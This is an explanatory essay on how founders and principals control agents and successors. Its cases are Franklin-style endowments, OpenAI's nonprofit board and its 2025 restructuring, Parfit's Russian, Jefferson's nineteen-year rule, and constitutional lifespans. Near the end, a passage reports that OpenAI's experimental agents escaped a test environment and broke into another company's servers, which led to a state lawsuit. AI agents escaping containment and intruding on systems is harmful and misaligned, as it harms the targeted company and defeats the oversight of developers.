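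The case for lasting foundations is that the interests of people who will live later matter as much as ours, and that some of their problems will be ones nobody has thought of yet. Galle cites Michael Klausner, a legal scholar who argues that policy should not prefer spending today simply because it comes sooner. But Henry Hansmann argues that later generations will probably be richer and so will need the money less. Neither argument depends on how loyal managers are, but disloyal managers make saving for later generations less worthwhile.

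### Spending now or paying others to act later

Franklin could have lent his £2,000 to apprentices during his lifetime and watched the results. Donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible, have also debated whether to give now or later. MacAskill notes in *When should an effective altruist donate?* that people judge this choice inconsistently. They find it odd for an individual to save now and give later, yet sensible for Harvard to keep most of its endowment invested.

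The economist Philip Trammell has argued for waiting, which he calls patient philanthropy. Most people and governments want benefits soon, and they pay interest to borrow money now. A donor who cares as much about people a century from now as about people today is more patient, and can earn that interest by waiting. If the donor invests while others spend, the donor's fund becomes a growing share of the world's resources. It can then be spent when the best opportunity comes, even if that is long after the donor's death.

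MacAskill gives some reasons to donate sooner. Average world income per person rose by about 4.3% a year over 25 years, after adjusting for price differences between countries, and as poor people become richer it costs more to help them by the same amount. But some problems get worse as the world grows. Americans raised 1.8 billion animals for food in 1960 and 9.2 billion in 2015, so a donor who cares about farm animals has not missed the chance to help. Another reason to donate sooner is that a donor who waits may lose the will to give. Putting the money into a fund that can pay only charities solves that problem, but the donor or the fund's later managers may still change their minds about which charities deserve it.

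In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord asks when people should work on threats to humanity's survival. He thinks we see distant threats less clearly than near ones. Someone who spends ten years on a distant threat may later find that another threat mattered more, or that others would have done the work anyway. He suggests that specific research done too early could be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

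Other kinds of work are more valuable when done early. Correcting a movement's direction helps more the sooner it happens, and people who train early can use their skills for more of their careers. An hour spent recruiting could produce a hundred hours of work later. Some research also has to start early because its stages must be done one after another, although Ord is unsure how many years this requires. When he wrote, experts in one survey gave roughly human-level AI an even chance of arriving by 2040. His argument for leaving direct work until later weakens as the expected date gets closer.

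Franklin's bequests support Ord's point about nearsightedness. His detailed rules for married craftsmen under 25 were of little use within 50 years. The parts in which he gave people money and let them choose how to use it still worked in 1991.

### A fund that grows but may be lost

A government can seize a fund, or the people running it can adopt aims that the founder would have rejected. The table shows £1,000 growing at 5% a year, with a constant yearly chance of losing everything in one of these ways. The expected value is the amount in a surviving fund multiplied by the chance that it survives.

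| Years | Value if it survives | Chance of survival at 2% risk | Expected value at 2% risk | Chance of survival at 6% risk | Expected value at 6% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | £1,629 | 82% | £1,331 | 54% | £877 |
| 50 | £11,467 | 36% | £4,176 | 4.5% | £520 |
| 100 | £131,501 | 13% | £17,440 | 0.2% | £270 |
| 200 | £17.3 million | 1.8% | £304,000 | 0.0004% | £73 |

At a 2% annual risk, the expected value grows by about 2.9% a year, because 1.05 × 0.98 = 1.029. At a 6% risk, it shrinks by about 1.3% a year, so waiting loses money on average. The break-even risk is about 4.8% a year.

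Even at 2%, waiting is less attractive than it looks, because the fund is probably gone after 35 years and the large average comes from the few cases in which it lasts. If good opportunities also become 3% more expensive each year, the expected good the fund can do falls slightly each year.

A donor does not have to choose between spending everything now and spending nothing for a century. In a standard economic model of saving, the best share of the fund to spend each year is approximately

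[δ + (η − 1)r]/η,

where δ is the yearly risk of losing the fund, r is the rate of return, and η measures how quickly extra spending in any one year loses its value. If doubling a year's spending always adds the same amount of good, η is 1 and the share is simply δ. The donor who faces a 2% risk should then spend 2% a year, which is well below the 5% that American law requires of foundations. At a 6% risk the donor should spend 6% a year and let the fund run down.

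The answer therefore depends heavily on a risk that nobody has measured well. MacAskill cites the 0.1% annual chance of human extinction used in the Stern Review, a British government report on climate change, but that figure was a modelling assumption and leaves out the risk that an endowment is seized or its aims change. Galle's results describe a single change when a donor dies and do not give a yearly rate. Informal counts within effective altruism suggest that from a few percent to more than 10% of committed people drop out each year. These counts follow small groups for only a few years, and an endowment with a charter that a court can enforce may keep its aims much more reliably than a person in their twenties.

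Historical examples of lost endowments are easier to find than rates of loss. In 1547 the English Crown took over the chantries, endowments that paid priests to pray for their founders' souls, because the country's religion had changed. It took them all at once, so a founder who had divided his money among ten chantries to reduce the risk would still have lost all of it.

Both of Franklin's funds lasted 200 years, which would be very unlikely if each had faced a 2% chance of total loss every year. But people study these two funds because they lasted, and many others must have vanished unstudied, which makes it hard to estimate how often such funds are lost. It is even harder to estimate how often their aims change, since that depends on whether a loan to a medical student counts as a change.

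## OpenAI's nonprofit board and the company it was meant to govern

OpenAI, the charity behind ChatGPT, had a subsidiary that within a few years was worth thousands of times what the charity itself had to spend. The charity's directors had the legal right to dismiss the subsidiary's chief executive, Sam Altman. They did so in November 2023, but within five days they had agreed to take him back.

### A charity with a company inside it

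OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most valuable work as well as people can, benefits all of humanity. Elon Musk, a cofounder, gave $38 million. The research soon needed more computing power than donors would pay for, so in 2019 the nonprofit set up a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money.

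The subsidiary capped what investors could earn. The first investors could receive up to 100 times what they put in, and anything above the caps would go to the charity. Microsoft, which became the main backer, invested more than $13 billion from 2019 on and reportedly had a claim to about 49% of the profits, according to The Decoder.

Investors got no vote on who ran the company. The charity's board governed both organisations, appointed the chief executive and chose its own new members. It also had the right to decide when OpenAI had reached AGI, after which Microsoft's licence would not cover new technology.

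The board's principal was humanity, which cannot give instructions or dismiss anyone. Delaware law partly addresses this by having the state's attorney general represent a charity's beneficiaries. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". Day to day, the board's loyalty depended on its legal duty to the mission and on a rule that independent directors held no shares in the company. That rule removed one reason to betray the mission but did not give the directors the time, staff or information to supervise a fast-growing company.

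### Five days in November 2023

By November 2023 the board had six members. Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked for the company. The three outsiders were Quora's chief executive Adam D'Angelo, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley and the policy researcher Helen Toner. On 17 November Sutskever and the outsiders dismissed Altman, removed Brockman as chair and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. The announcement from OpenAI (2023) described the charity as the "overall governing body for all OpenAI activities".

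The directors' only stated reason for removing Altman was that he had not been "consistently candid" with them, which had hindered the board's "ability to exercise its responsibilities", as quoted in IT World Canada's *Altman out at OpenAI; Murati appointed interim CEO*. They gave no examples. Brockman resigned the same day.

Over the weekend, investors and senior staff pressed the board to reverse its decision. Murati joined the effort to bring Altman back, so on Sunday the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming service Twitch. Microsoft then announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new research group.

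On Monday employees published a letter threatening to follow Altman and Brockman to Microsoft unless the whole board resigned and reinstated both men. They wrote that Microsoft had promised a job to everyone at OpenAI. They also alleged that the directors had told managers that destroying the company could be "consistent with the mission". More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, including Sutskever, who said he regretted his part in Altman's dismissal.

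Employees also had money at stake. Investors were about to buy some of their shares at a company valuation of around $86 billion, and the sale was in doubt without Altman. Shear threatened to resign unless the board showed him evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. Late on Tuesday the board agreed to reinstate Altman. Sutskever, McCauley and Toner left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a technology executive, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, joined him.

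Nobody had the legal power to remove the directors. They gave way because the company they governed was about to lose nearly all its staff.

### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In its model, a principal and an agent each try to learn which of several projects is worth doing. Some projects are bad enough that anyone who has learned nothing would rather do nothing than pick at random.

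If the principal finds out, which happens with probability E, she imposes her favourite project. If only the agent finds out, he proposes his own favourite and she approves it, because on average it is better for her than nothing. He then has real authority without any formal authority. When the agent finds out with probability e, the principal can expect

EB + (1 − E)eαB,

less the cost of her own inquiries. B is the value to her of her favourite project, and α is the fraction of that value she gets on average from his.

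The agent puts less effort into finding projects if he expects the principal to overrule him, so e falls as E rises. The table applies this to a board and its managers, with invented figures. The board values its own favourite project at 100 and the managers' favourite at 60, and e = 1 − E.

| Chance that the board finds out | Chance that the managers find out | Board's favourite goes ahead | Managers' favourite goes ahead | Nothing goes ahead | Expected value to the board |
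|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 60 |
| 20% | 80% | 20% | 64% | 16% | 58.4 |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% | 25% | 65 |
| 80% | 20% | 80% | 4% | 16% | 82.4 |

A board that finds out nothing has no real authority and still gets 60. A board that finds out a fifth of the time gets slightly less, because its interference discourages the managers more than its knowledge helps. With these figures, a board has to find out more than a third of the time to get more than 60. Rubber-stamping may therefore be sensible for busy part-time directors, and Aghion and Tirole expect more of it when the principal is overloaded or decisions are urgent.

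This describes OpenAI's board before the dismissal fairly well. The directors' complaint about candour was that they could not find things out. Toner said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter.

The model describes the following five days badly. In the model, a principal who knows what she wants can always overrule the agent. OpenAI's directors knew what they wanted and overruled their agent, but their decision was reversed.

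A variant that Aghion and Tirole call contingent delegation comes closer. The agent acts without asking permission, and the principal can stop him afterwards, but only at a cost. Suppose stopping him is worth 30 to her in a minor case and 80 in a serious one. If stopping him costs 50, she steps in only when the case is serious. If it costs 90, she never steps in, although her formal rights are unchanged.

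In this way, the employees' letter and Microsoft's offer increased what the board stood to lose by dismissing Altman. In Aghion and Tirole's variant, however, the principal faces a fixed loss and knows its size in advance, whereas at OpenAI the agents increased the loss after the board had acted. OpenAI's directors could quickly appoint a new chief executive, but like the owner of Hart's coal mine, they depended on people they could not replace, in their case 700 researchers and engineers.

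### Whether the board used its power badly

On another reading, the directors had real power and wasted it. They gave staff no explanation that anyone could check. The first interim chief executive they appointed wanted her predecessor back, and the second threatened to leave. They also lost the support of a director who had voted with them. They told Microsoft only minutes before they told the public.

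The law firm WilmerHale, which the new board hired to investigate, supported much of this in March 2024. It found that the old board had acted within its discretion, but in a hurry, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond. It attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. It also found that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. That last finding deserves less weight than the one about the rushed process, which the public record confirms. The investigators reported to a board that had taken office as part of the deal to bring Altman back, and OpenAI published only a summary of their findings.

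Better preparation might have worked. Employees who had seen strong evidence might have been slower to sign, and a successor who agreed with the board could have spoken for it. But it would have meant telling more people, and any of them could have warned Altman, who was better placed than the directors to rally the staff. However well the board explained itself, there would still have been the share sale and Microsoft's willingness to hire everyone. The board's mistakes probably help to explain why it lost so quickly and completely, but it needed the employees' consent in the first place because of the structure.

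The board's defeat was only partial. Altman returned without a board seat and regained one only in March 2024, after the investigation. The charity also kept all its legal powers, which mattered when the company tried to free itself from them.

### The attorneys general and the 2025 recapitalisation

In 2024 OpenAI began planning a restructuring that would have ended the charity's oversight of the business. An American charity must use its assets for its charitable purpose, and a state attorney general can sue to enforce this. Delaware had authority because OpenAI is incorporated there, and California because the charity holds assets there. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, opened a review in October 2024, hired her own lawyers and financial advisers, and coordinated with her Californian counterpart, Rob Bonta.

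Under pressure from the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the charity would stay in control. The attorneys general negotiated terms for several more months. OpenAI completed the recapitalisation on 28 October 2025, and both said they would not object.

The charity is now the OpenAI Foundation, and the business is OpenAI Group. OpenAI Group is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. Ordinary shares replaced the capped returns. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the foundation received 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion at the time, and Microsoft about 27%. Employees, former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The foundation also has a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

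The foundation controls the company through a separate class of shares, Class N, rather than through its 26% stake. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) describes these shares. Their holder alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them. The company also needs the foundation's written approval to change its mission, to sell itself or most of its assets, or to give other shareholders a vote on directors. Selling more ordinary shares to investors therefore reduces the foundation's share of the profits but not its control.

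A safety committee of the foundation's board can require the company to take precautions, or even to halt a release that the company's own rules would allow. On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board but may attend its meetings and see its papers.

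These terms have some obvious gaps. When the recapitalisation closed, seven of the foundation's eight directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board, so largely the same people supervised the company and ran it. The terms required one more director besides Kolter to leave the company's board within a year. The company's own compliance officer helps train the directors who serve on both boards about where their loyalties lie.

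The foundation's board may also give up its Class N shares. It must give California 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change that would end its control, but the notice requirement does not give the state a veto. Bonta or a successor who objected would have three weeks to persuade the board or prepare to go to court.

An attorney general is also an agent, with aims beyond those of the beneficiaries. OpenAI's first promise in the memorandum is to keep its headquarters in California, which helps the state's jobs and tax revenue but does very little for the rest of humanity. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that California attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and its rival Anthropic, and that the money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus.

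### OpenAI's defence and the critics' case

OpenAI's main defence is that a mission to build AGI safely is worth nothing if the organisation cannot afford to build it. Its finances support this argument. OpenAI is on course to spend $45 billion more than it takes in during 2026, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026). The charity began 2025 with about $14 million, which would have covered a shortfall at that rate for less than three hours.

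The other part of the defence is that the charity is now rich. Taylor (2025), the board's chair, argued in *Built to benefit everyone* that the foundation's stake grows as the company does, and announced a $25 billion commitment to health research and to protecting society against the risks of AI. The stake was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, including $26.8 billion for the warrant. That made the foundation the largest charity in the United States, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

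The foundation gave away about $41 million in 2025, or 0.02% of those assets. That comparison is a little unfair, since it had owned the shares for only two months and they are hard to sell. IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026) reports that the foundation has since approved $1 billion of grants in eight months. That is still only 0.6% of its assets. The OpenAI Foundation is not legally a private foundation, so it does not have to distribute the 5% required of private foundations, which would come to more than $8 billion.

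Some critics think the charity sold too cheaply. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports the writer Zvi Mowshowitz's argument that a fair price would have left it with more than half of the company. Under the old caps, the charity would have received most of the gains if AGI had made the company worth many trillions of dollars. It gave up that claim for a 26% stake and a warrant. How good the exchange was depends on how likely such an outcome is. OpenAI can reply that investors would not have kept supplying tens of billions of dollars a year under a cap, and that without this money the charity's larger share could have been worthless.

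Others doubt that the charity's control means much. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called it "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). The board did try to exert control when it dismissed Altman, though WilmerHale's summary suggests that it acted because it distrusted him, not because of a disagreement about safety. The attempt failed, so it supports Weissman's argument more than it weakens it.

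### Where things stand in December 2026

Musk sued OpenAI, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft, accusing them of "stealing a charity" and claiming $150 billion (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). In May 2026 a jury in Oakland took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late, and the judge adopted its verdict. Any harm to him had come before cut-off dates in 2021 and 2022 (IBTimes Australia, 2026, *Musk-Altman Feud Latest*). Musk, who now runs a competing AI company, said he would appeal. The verdict did not settle whether OpenAI had broken its promises to its donors, and it left enforcement mainly to the attorneys general.

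Bonta sued OpenAI in November 2026, after its experimental AI agents escaped from a test environment in July and broke into the servers of another AI company, Hugging Face. He alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards. He wants a court to order changes and make the company give up profits from the practices at issue, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that every major AI laboratory faces the same problem, and that it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

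The suit names the foundation as well as the company, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, so Bonta is treating the body that should have restrained the company as also at fault. His claims of public nuisance and unfair competition do not depend on OpenAI's charitable status. He also accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas with little more than blog posts and redacted messages, although the 2025 memorandum had promised him regular meetings and timely information.

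The attack happened during testing, so the safety committee's best-known power, to stop a release, would not have prevented it. The committee also has authority over how the company develops its models, but using it depends on knowing what happens inside the company's test systems. E represents this kind of knowledge in Aghion and Tirole's model.

The foundation still controls the company, but its ownership is changing. Investors valued the company at $852 billion in March 2026. In July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had proposed giving the US government a 5% stake (Avcioglu, 2026, *OpenAI proposes 5% stake for US government amid Washington pressure*). Denar's *„OpenAI“ очекува годинава да потроши 45 милијарди долари* reports that OpenAI is now seeking another $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and Brockman expects it to be ready to list on the stock market in 2027. People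 who buy shares then will not be able to vote on directors unless the foundation agrees.

### Control of an asset the principal could not pay for

As the company grew, the charity's legal rights over it stayed much the same, but using them became harder. Dismissing the head of a small research laboratory in 2016 would have upset a few dozen people. By 2023 the same decision threatened a share sale, a $13 billion investment and hundreds of careers, and the people who stood to lose could act together. The charity had so little money and expertise of its own that it could not carry on without them.

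The recapitalisation made the principal, the foundation, rich, but its wealth depends on the success of its agent, the company. If halting a release cut the company's value by a tenth, the foundation's ordinary shares would lose about $14 billion, more than 300 times what it gave away in 2025. The rule that directors may consider only the mission when they decide on safety is meant to stop them from considering such losses. It is hard to enforce because nobody else can see why a director voted against a delay.

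A foundation can keep control of a company as it grows. The Novo Nordisk Foundation in Denmark owns a little over a quarter of the drug company Novo Nordisk, a share similar to the OpenAI Foundation's in its company, and has about three-quarters of the votes. In 2025 it disagreed with the company's board over who should sit on it. The chair and six other directors left, and the foundation's chair took over as chair of the company. OpenAI's employees could have resumed their work at Microsoft, which had the computers and a licence to OpenAI's technology, whereas Novo Nordisk's employees could not have taken its patents and factories to a competitor. The 2025 agreements strengthened the OpenAI Foundation's legal rights but did not make OpenAI's employees easier to replace.

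## Later generations and future selves as agents

One person can have a principal–agent problem alone, because anyone who makes plans for later life relies on an older self to carry them out, and the older self may no longer want to.

### Parfit's Russian

Derek Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, imagined a young Russian in the nineteenth century who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and wants to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent, and he makes her promise to refuse even if he asks. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should regard him as a "corrupted later self" and not as the man she made the promise to. In middle age he does ask, and tells her that he releases her from the promise, which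 raises the question of whether the older man can release her from a promise she made to the younger one.

Most people think that someone who receives a promise can always release the person who made it. Parfit compares the case to a general who orders his troops to attack at dawn and to disregard any later order. If he then orders a retreat, they should retreat. There are exceptions when something clouds a person's judgement. A friend who has promised never to give a smoker cigarettes can refuse however hard the smoker begs, and Odysseus had himself tied to the mast because he knew what the Sirens' song would do to him. But the Russian is calm and in his right mind, so these exceptions do not cover him.

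Parfit's answer depends on his view that what matters in being the same person over time is psychological connections, such as memories, intentions and lasting traits of character. These weaken by degrees. If they become weak enough, the wife may reasonably think of her middle-aged husband as somebody else. Her promise then resembles one she made to a friend, now dead, to help his children, and nobody can release her from it. Parfit (1973) stressed in *Later selves and moral principles*, an earlier version of the argument, that his view of persons makes such claims more plausible but does not entail them.

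In *Parfit and the Russians*, Beck (1989) argued against Parfit from Parfit's own principles. If the husband has become a different self, the young man had no right to bind him, because on Parfit's view people can bind only themselves. The wife has also had about twenty years to change, so she may no longer owe what her younger self promised. Her marriage vows would lapse for the same reason. Beck adds that the husband still has many of the young man's memories and traits, so he may also keep some of the young man's right to release her.

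The objections about the wife hold only if she has changed as much as her husband, but in Parfit's story she has stayed loyal to the young man. The objection about the husband is harder to answer. People may give away property they own even if their heirs were hoping for it, but the young Russian did not yet own the estates.

Christine Korsgaard argued in *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency* (1989) that people have to treat their later selves as partners in the same life, because each person has one body and must decide what to do with it, and because most of what people care about, such as a career or a friendship, takes years. She rejected the idea that facts about memory and character settle who someone is. On her view, people can change enormously and remain the same person if they bring about the change themselves, but not if something outside them imposes it.

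This suggests that the wife should ask how her husband lost his ideals. If he gave up socialism through reading and argument, he is still the man she promised and can release her. If his opinions decayed as he got used to the idea of being rich, his claim is weaker. Many real changes fall between these two cases, and Korsgaard leaves open what to think about someone transformed by a tragedy.

### Jefferson's nineteen years

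Parfit compared a person's successive selves to the successive periods of a nation's history. In 1789, Thomas Jefferson argued in *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison* that the earlier periods of a nation's history cannot bind the later ones, because "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living". Usufruct is the right to use property and take what it produces without owning it. The historian Herbert Sloan (1993) points out in *The Earth Belongs in Usufruct to the Living* that this principle was already a cliché. Jefferson used it to work out how long a law can last.

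Jefferson began with an imaginary society in which everyone is born on the same day, comes of age at 21 and dies at 55. At 21 its members could take on debts for 34 years, and at 54 for only one, because a longer debt would fall on people who had never agreed to it. In a real society somebody dies and somebody comes of age every day. He therefore set the limit at the moment when most of the adults who made a decision are dead.

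He found that moment using a table by the French naturalist Buffon, which gave the ages at which 23,994 people had died. He imagined a country with that many births a year and the same pattern of deaths. It would always have 617,703 inhabitants, of whom 348,417 would be over 21. Half of those adults would be dead in 18 years and eight months, which he rounded to 19 years. The result depends on how long people live. In a steady population where everyone lived to 81, half the adults would be dead after 30 years.

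Jefferson concluded that every public debt, law and constitution expires after 19 years, and that enforcing it for longer is "an act of force, and not of right". He imagined Louis XV borrowing from Genoa to pay for his generation's pleasures, on terms that required no interest for 19 years and then 12⅝% a year for ever, which is 5% interest on a debt that has already compounded at 5% for 19 years. He thought the next generation would owe nothing. He hoped that limiting borrowing would also discourage wars. He also meant the principle to cover perpetual gifts to churches, hospitals and colleges, so it would have ended Benjamin Franklin's two-hundred-year bequests in about 1809.

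Jefferson wanted old laws to lapse unless a new majority renewed them. He thought the power to repeal laws did not give the living enough control, because repeal is much harder than it sounds. The people cannot all assemble, their representation is unequal, their representatives are sometimes corrupt, and every proposal has to get past various checks.

In *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson* (February 1790), Madison replied that a constitution with an expiry date would never earn the respect that comes with age, would encourage factions and might leave the country with no government. He also thought that if ordinary laws lapsed, most property rights would lapse with them. Property would lose value as the date approached, and people would fight over whether to restore the old rights or write new ones.

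On debts, Madison argued that nature gives the living only the earth in its natural state, so they owe something for the improvements the dead made to it. A debt taken on to repel an invader also benefits people not yet born, and 19 years might not be enough to repay it. He proposed that each generation should pass on debts no larger than the benefits it passes on. This test is fairer than Jefferson's 19-year limit, but the generation that borrows also estimates the benefits, acting as an agent for people who cannot check its figures.

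Madison also defended tacit assent, the idea that people who do not object to a law have accepted it. Without it, he argued, even majority votes would not bind anyone who came of age after a country's founding, since they had never agreed to majority rule. But silence is good evidence of agreement only where objecting has some chance of success, and Jefferson had denied that it did.

### When to leave a decision to successors

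Jefferson's limit is the same for every decision, but a founder who cares about results would want to settle some matters now and leave others to successors, depending on how quickly the facts and the successors' aims are likely to change.

Suppose someone has to set a quantity for year t, such as the size of a reserve fund. The founder's loss from a wrong figure is the square of the error, so an error of 2 gives a loss of 4. The right figure follows a random walk, changing each year by an unpredictable amount with mean zero and variance σ². The best choice for someone deciding now is today's right figure. The variances of the independent yearly changes add up, so the expected loss is σ²t.

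A successor in year t knows the facts but wants something slightly different. If aims drift steadily by d a year, the successor misses the founder's ideal by dt, at a cost of (dt)². Leaving the decision to the successor is better when

d²t² < σ²t, which simplifies to t < σ²/d².

With σ² = 4 and d = 0.2, the limit is 100 years.

| Years ahead | Expected loss if the founder decides now | Loss if a successor decides |
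|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 4 |
| 50 | 200 | 100 |
| 100 | 400 | 400 |
| 200 | 800 | 1,600 |

The founder should leave the nearer decisions open and fix the distant ones, which is the opposite of Jefferson's rule. The right figure typically moves by 2 units in a single year, but random moves partly cancel out, so a century of them shifts it by only about 20. Steady drift doesn't cancel out, so at 0.2 a year it also reaches 20 in a century. Doubling the drift to 0.4 a year cuts the limit from 100 years to 25. If missing by 20 is only twice as bad as missing by 10, instead of four times as bad, the limit falls to about 64 years.

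Aims may also wander at random instead of moving steadily in one direction. If they do so with a variance of δ² a year, the successor's expected loss is δ²t, and the founder should leave the decision open whenever δ² is smaller than σ², however many years pass. If aims both drift and wander, the limit is (σ² − δ²)/d² years, so a δ² of 1 reduces the original limit of 100 years to 75.

The founder can also leave the decision open within limits. At 100 years, the expected loss is 400 whether the founder decides now or leaves the matter entirely open. Suppose the founder knows that successors will want too high a figure, and that the random moves follow a bell curve. A rule that lets the successor choose any figure up to about 10 units above today's right figure reduces the expected loss to about 258. Many constitutions similarly rule out a few choices and leave the rest to later majorities.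 The calculation assumes that somebody will enforce the rule.

Successors can also pass a decision on. In a published economic model of value drift, each generation either makes an irreversible decision or leaves it to the next one, which will know more but want something different. Using the figures above, suppose that a new generation takes charge every 30 years and somebody must decide by year 120. Waiting k years reduces the founder's loss from ignorance by 4k but adds a loss of 0.04k² from drift. The founder would do best if the generation of year 60 decided, which would be better than deciding at once by 96. But that generation would also rather wait than decide, and so would those of years 30 and 90. The decision would therefore slip to year 120, which is worse for the founder than deciding at once by 96. So the founder decides immediately, without the benefit of what later generations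 would have learned.

In principle, a government could fix this by taxing later generations to reward earlier ones for their patience, but it would have to move the money backwards in time, for instance through public debt. The model gives a different result if each generation's aims vary at random around the same average. A generation then passes the decision on only if its aims are not too unusual, since an unusual generation expects its successors to go against what it wants. The generations with the least typical aims therefore tend to make the irreversible decisions.

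### Successors who save too little

Economists have shown that a planner can have trouble with successors even without hidden action or hidden information. In 1956 Robert Strotz considered a person who gives extra weight to the present, and so plans to start saving next year but will want to put it off again when next year comes. Strotz described two ways to deal with this. The person can remove the later choice, as Odysseus did by having himself tied to the mast. If that is impossible, the person can work out what their later selves will do and choose the best plan those selves will follow.

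Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak applied the idea to generations in 1968. In their model, each generation cares about all the later ones, but cares most about itself. To see the conflict, suppose three generations share 90 units of wealth that earn no interest. Each weights its own consumption twice as heavily as each later generation's, and satisfaction rises with the logarithm of consumption.

| | First generation | Second generation | Third generation |
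|---|---|---|---|
| What the first generation wants | 45 | 22.5 | 22.5 |
| What happens | 45 | 30 | 15 |

The first generation regards its two successors as equals and wants them to share the remaining 45 equally. But the second generation cares about the third just as the first cared about the second, so it takes 30 and leaves 15.

A first generation that foresees this has a reason to save less, because the second generation will misspend part of the savings, and a reason to save more, because the third generation will otherwise get so little. In this example the two reasons cancel exactly. If satisfaction rose with the square root of consumption, the first generation would save about 28 units, compared with the 30 it would save if it could control how the second generation used the savings.

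Phelps and Pollak found that in a long line of generations, all would be better off if each saved somewhat more than it does. Each would lose a little by its own extra saving and gain from the extra saving of all later generations. But no generation can hold its successors to such an agreement, so one that wants them to save has to put the money, or the decision, out of their reach.

### How long constitutions last

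Constitutions are nations' most serious attempt to put decisions out of their successors' reach, and most fail fairly soon. In *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007) counted 792 constitutional systems in independent states between 1789 and 2006. Countries had replaced 518 of these and formally suspended another 82, leaving 192 in force. They estimated that more than half of all constitutions last less than 20 years. The Dominican Republic has written 29 since 1844. According to The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014), only 14 of 900 national constitutions have lasted a century.

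*The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009) puts a constitution's life expectancy at 19 years, the same as the limit Jefferson proposed. This is mostly a coincidence. Jefferson wanted constitutions to expire because the people who made them had died, but real ones more often end in a crisis, when a leader wants more power than the constitution allows. About half of replacements come within three years of a change of regime.

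If half of constitutions fail within 20 years and the risk is constant, a constitution has about a 3.4% chance of failing each year. This is one of the few measured rates at which founders' arrangements end. It probably overstates the risk to a charitable endowment, since fewer people have reason to overthrow one.

Some of what founders wrote may survive when their constitution is replaced. Elkins and his colleagues compared texts on 92 features and found that a new constitution correlates with the one it replaces at 0.53, where 1 is a perfect match. After a year of amendments, a constitution correlates with its earlier version at 0.98.

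A constitution can also survive while later generations change what it says or how they interpret it. Elkins and his colleagues found that constitutions last longer if they are easier to amend, because a leader who can change the rules has less reason to throw them out. According to The Local, Ginsburg and Melton gave this as the main reason Norway's 1814 constitution had lasted 200 years. Chile's 1980 constitution, which the dictator Augusto Pinochet commissioned, was amended many times and outlived his rule. In the United States, amendments are hard to pass, and Supreme Court judges have adapted an eighteenth-century text to modern life by interpreting it.

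A constitution may last because it leaves successors free to disagree with it, so its lifespan is a poor measure of how closely they follow its founders. The figures do show that a founder who tries to forbid too much risks losing the whole constitution, including the parts successors would have kept.

### Whether successors should obey

The calculations above measure results from the founder's point of view, so every change in successors' aims counts as a loss. Successors may wonder why they should adopt that point of view.

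One reason is that people have interests that outlive them. Most people care what happens to their children and their work after they die, and few think that a promise to a dying friend ends when the friend dies. Even someone who agrees with Jefferson that the dead have no rights may want people to respect wills, because they hope that others will respect their own.

This argument supports keeping promises, but successors have often made none. Parfit's Russian asked his wife to promise, whereas nobody asked the Americans of 1820 whether they accepted the Constitution of 1787. An employee agrees to take a job and gets paid for it, while a citizen is born under existing laws. Madison's appeal to inherited benefits partly fills this gap, since it is fair for people to pay for a harbour they use, but owing money for the harbour doesn't oblige them to share its builders' opinions. People's silence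 about a constitution is better evidence that they accept it when it is easy to change, so it is better evidence in Norway than in the United States.

Another reason to disobey is that successors may have become wiser. The American Constitution stopped Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808 and barred any amendment to that clause until then. Americans who turned against the slave trade in the 1790s departed from their founders' bargain, and hardly anyone today regrets that.

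If founders want to do what is right, not just what they now believe is right, their successors' moral learning is an advantage of waiting, as factual learning is. In the calculation above, it counts toward σ² rather than d. A founder who expected all changes in values to be improvements should leave every decision open.

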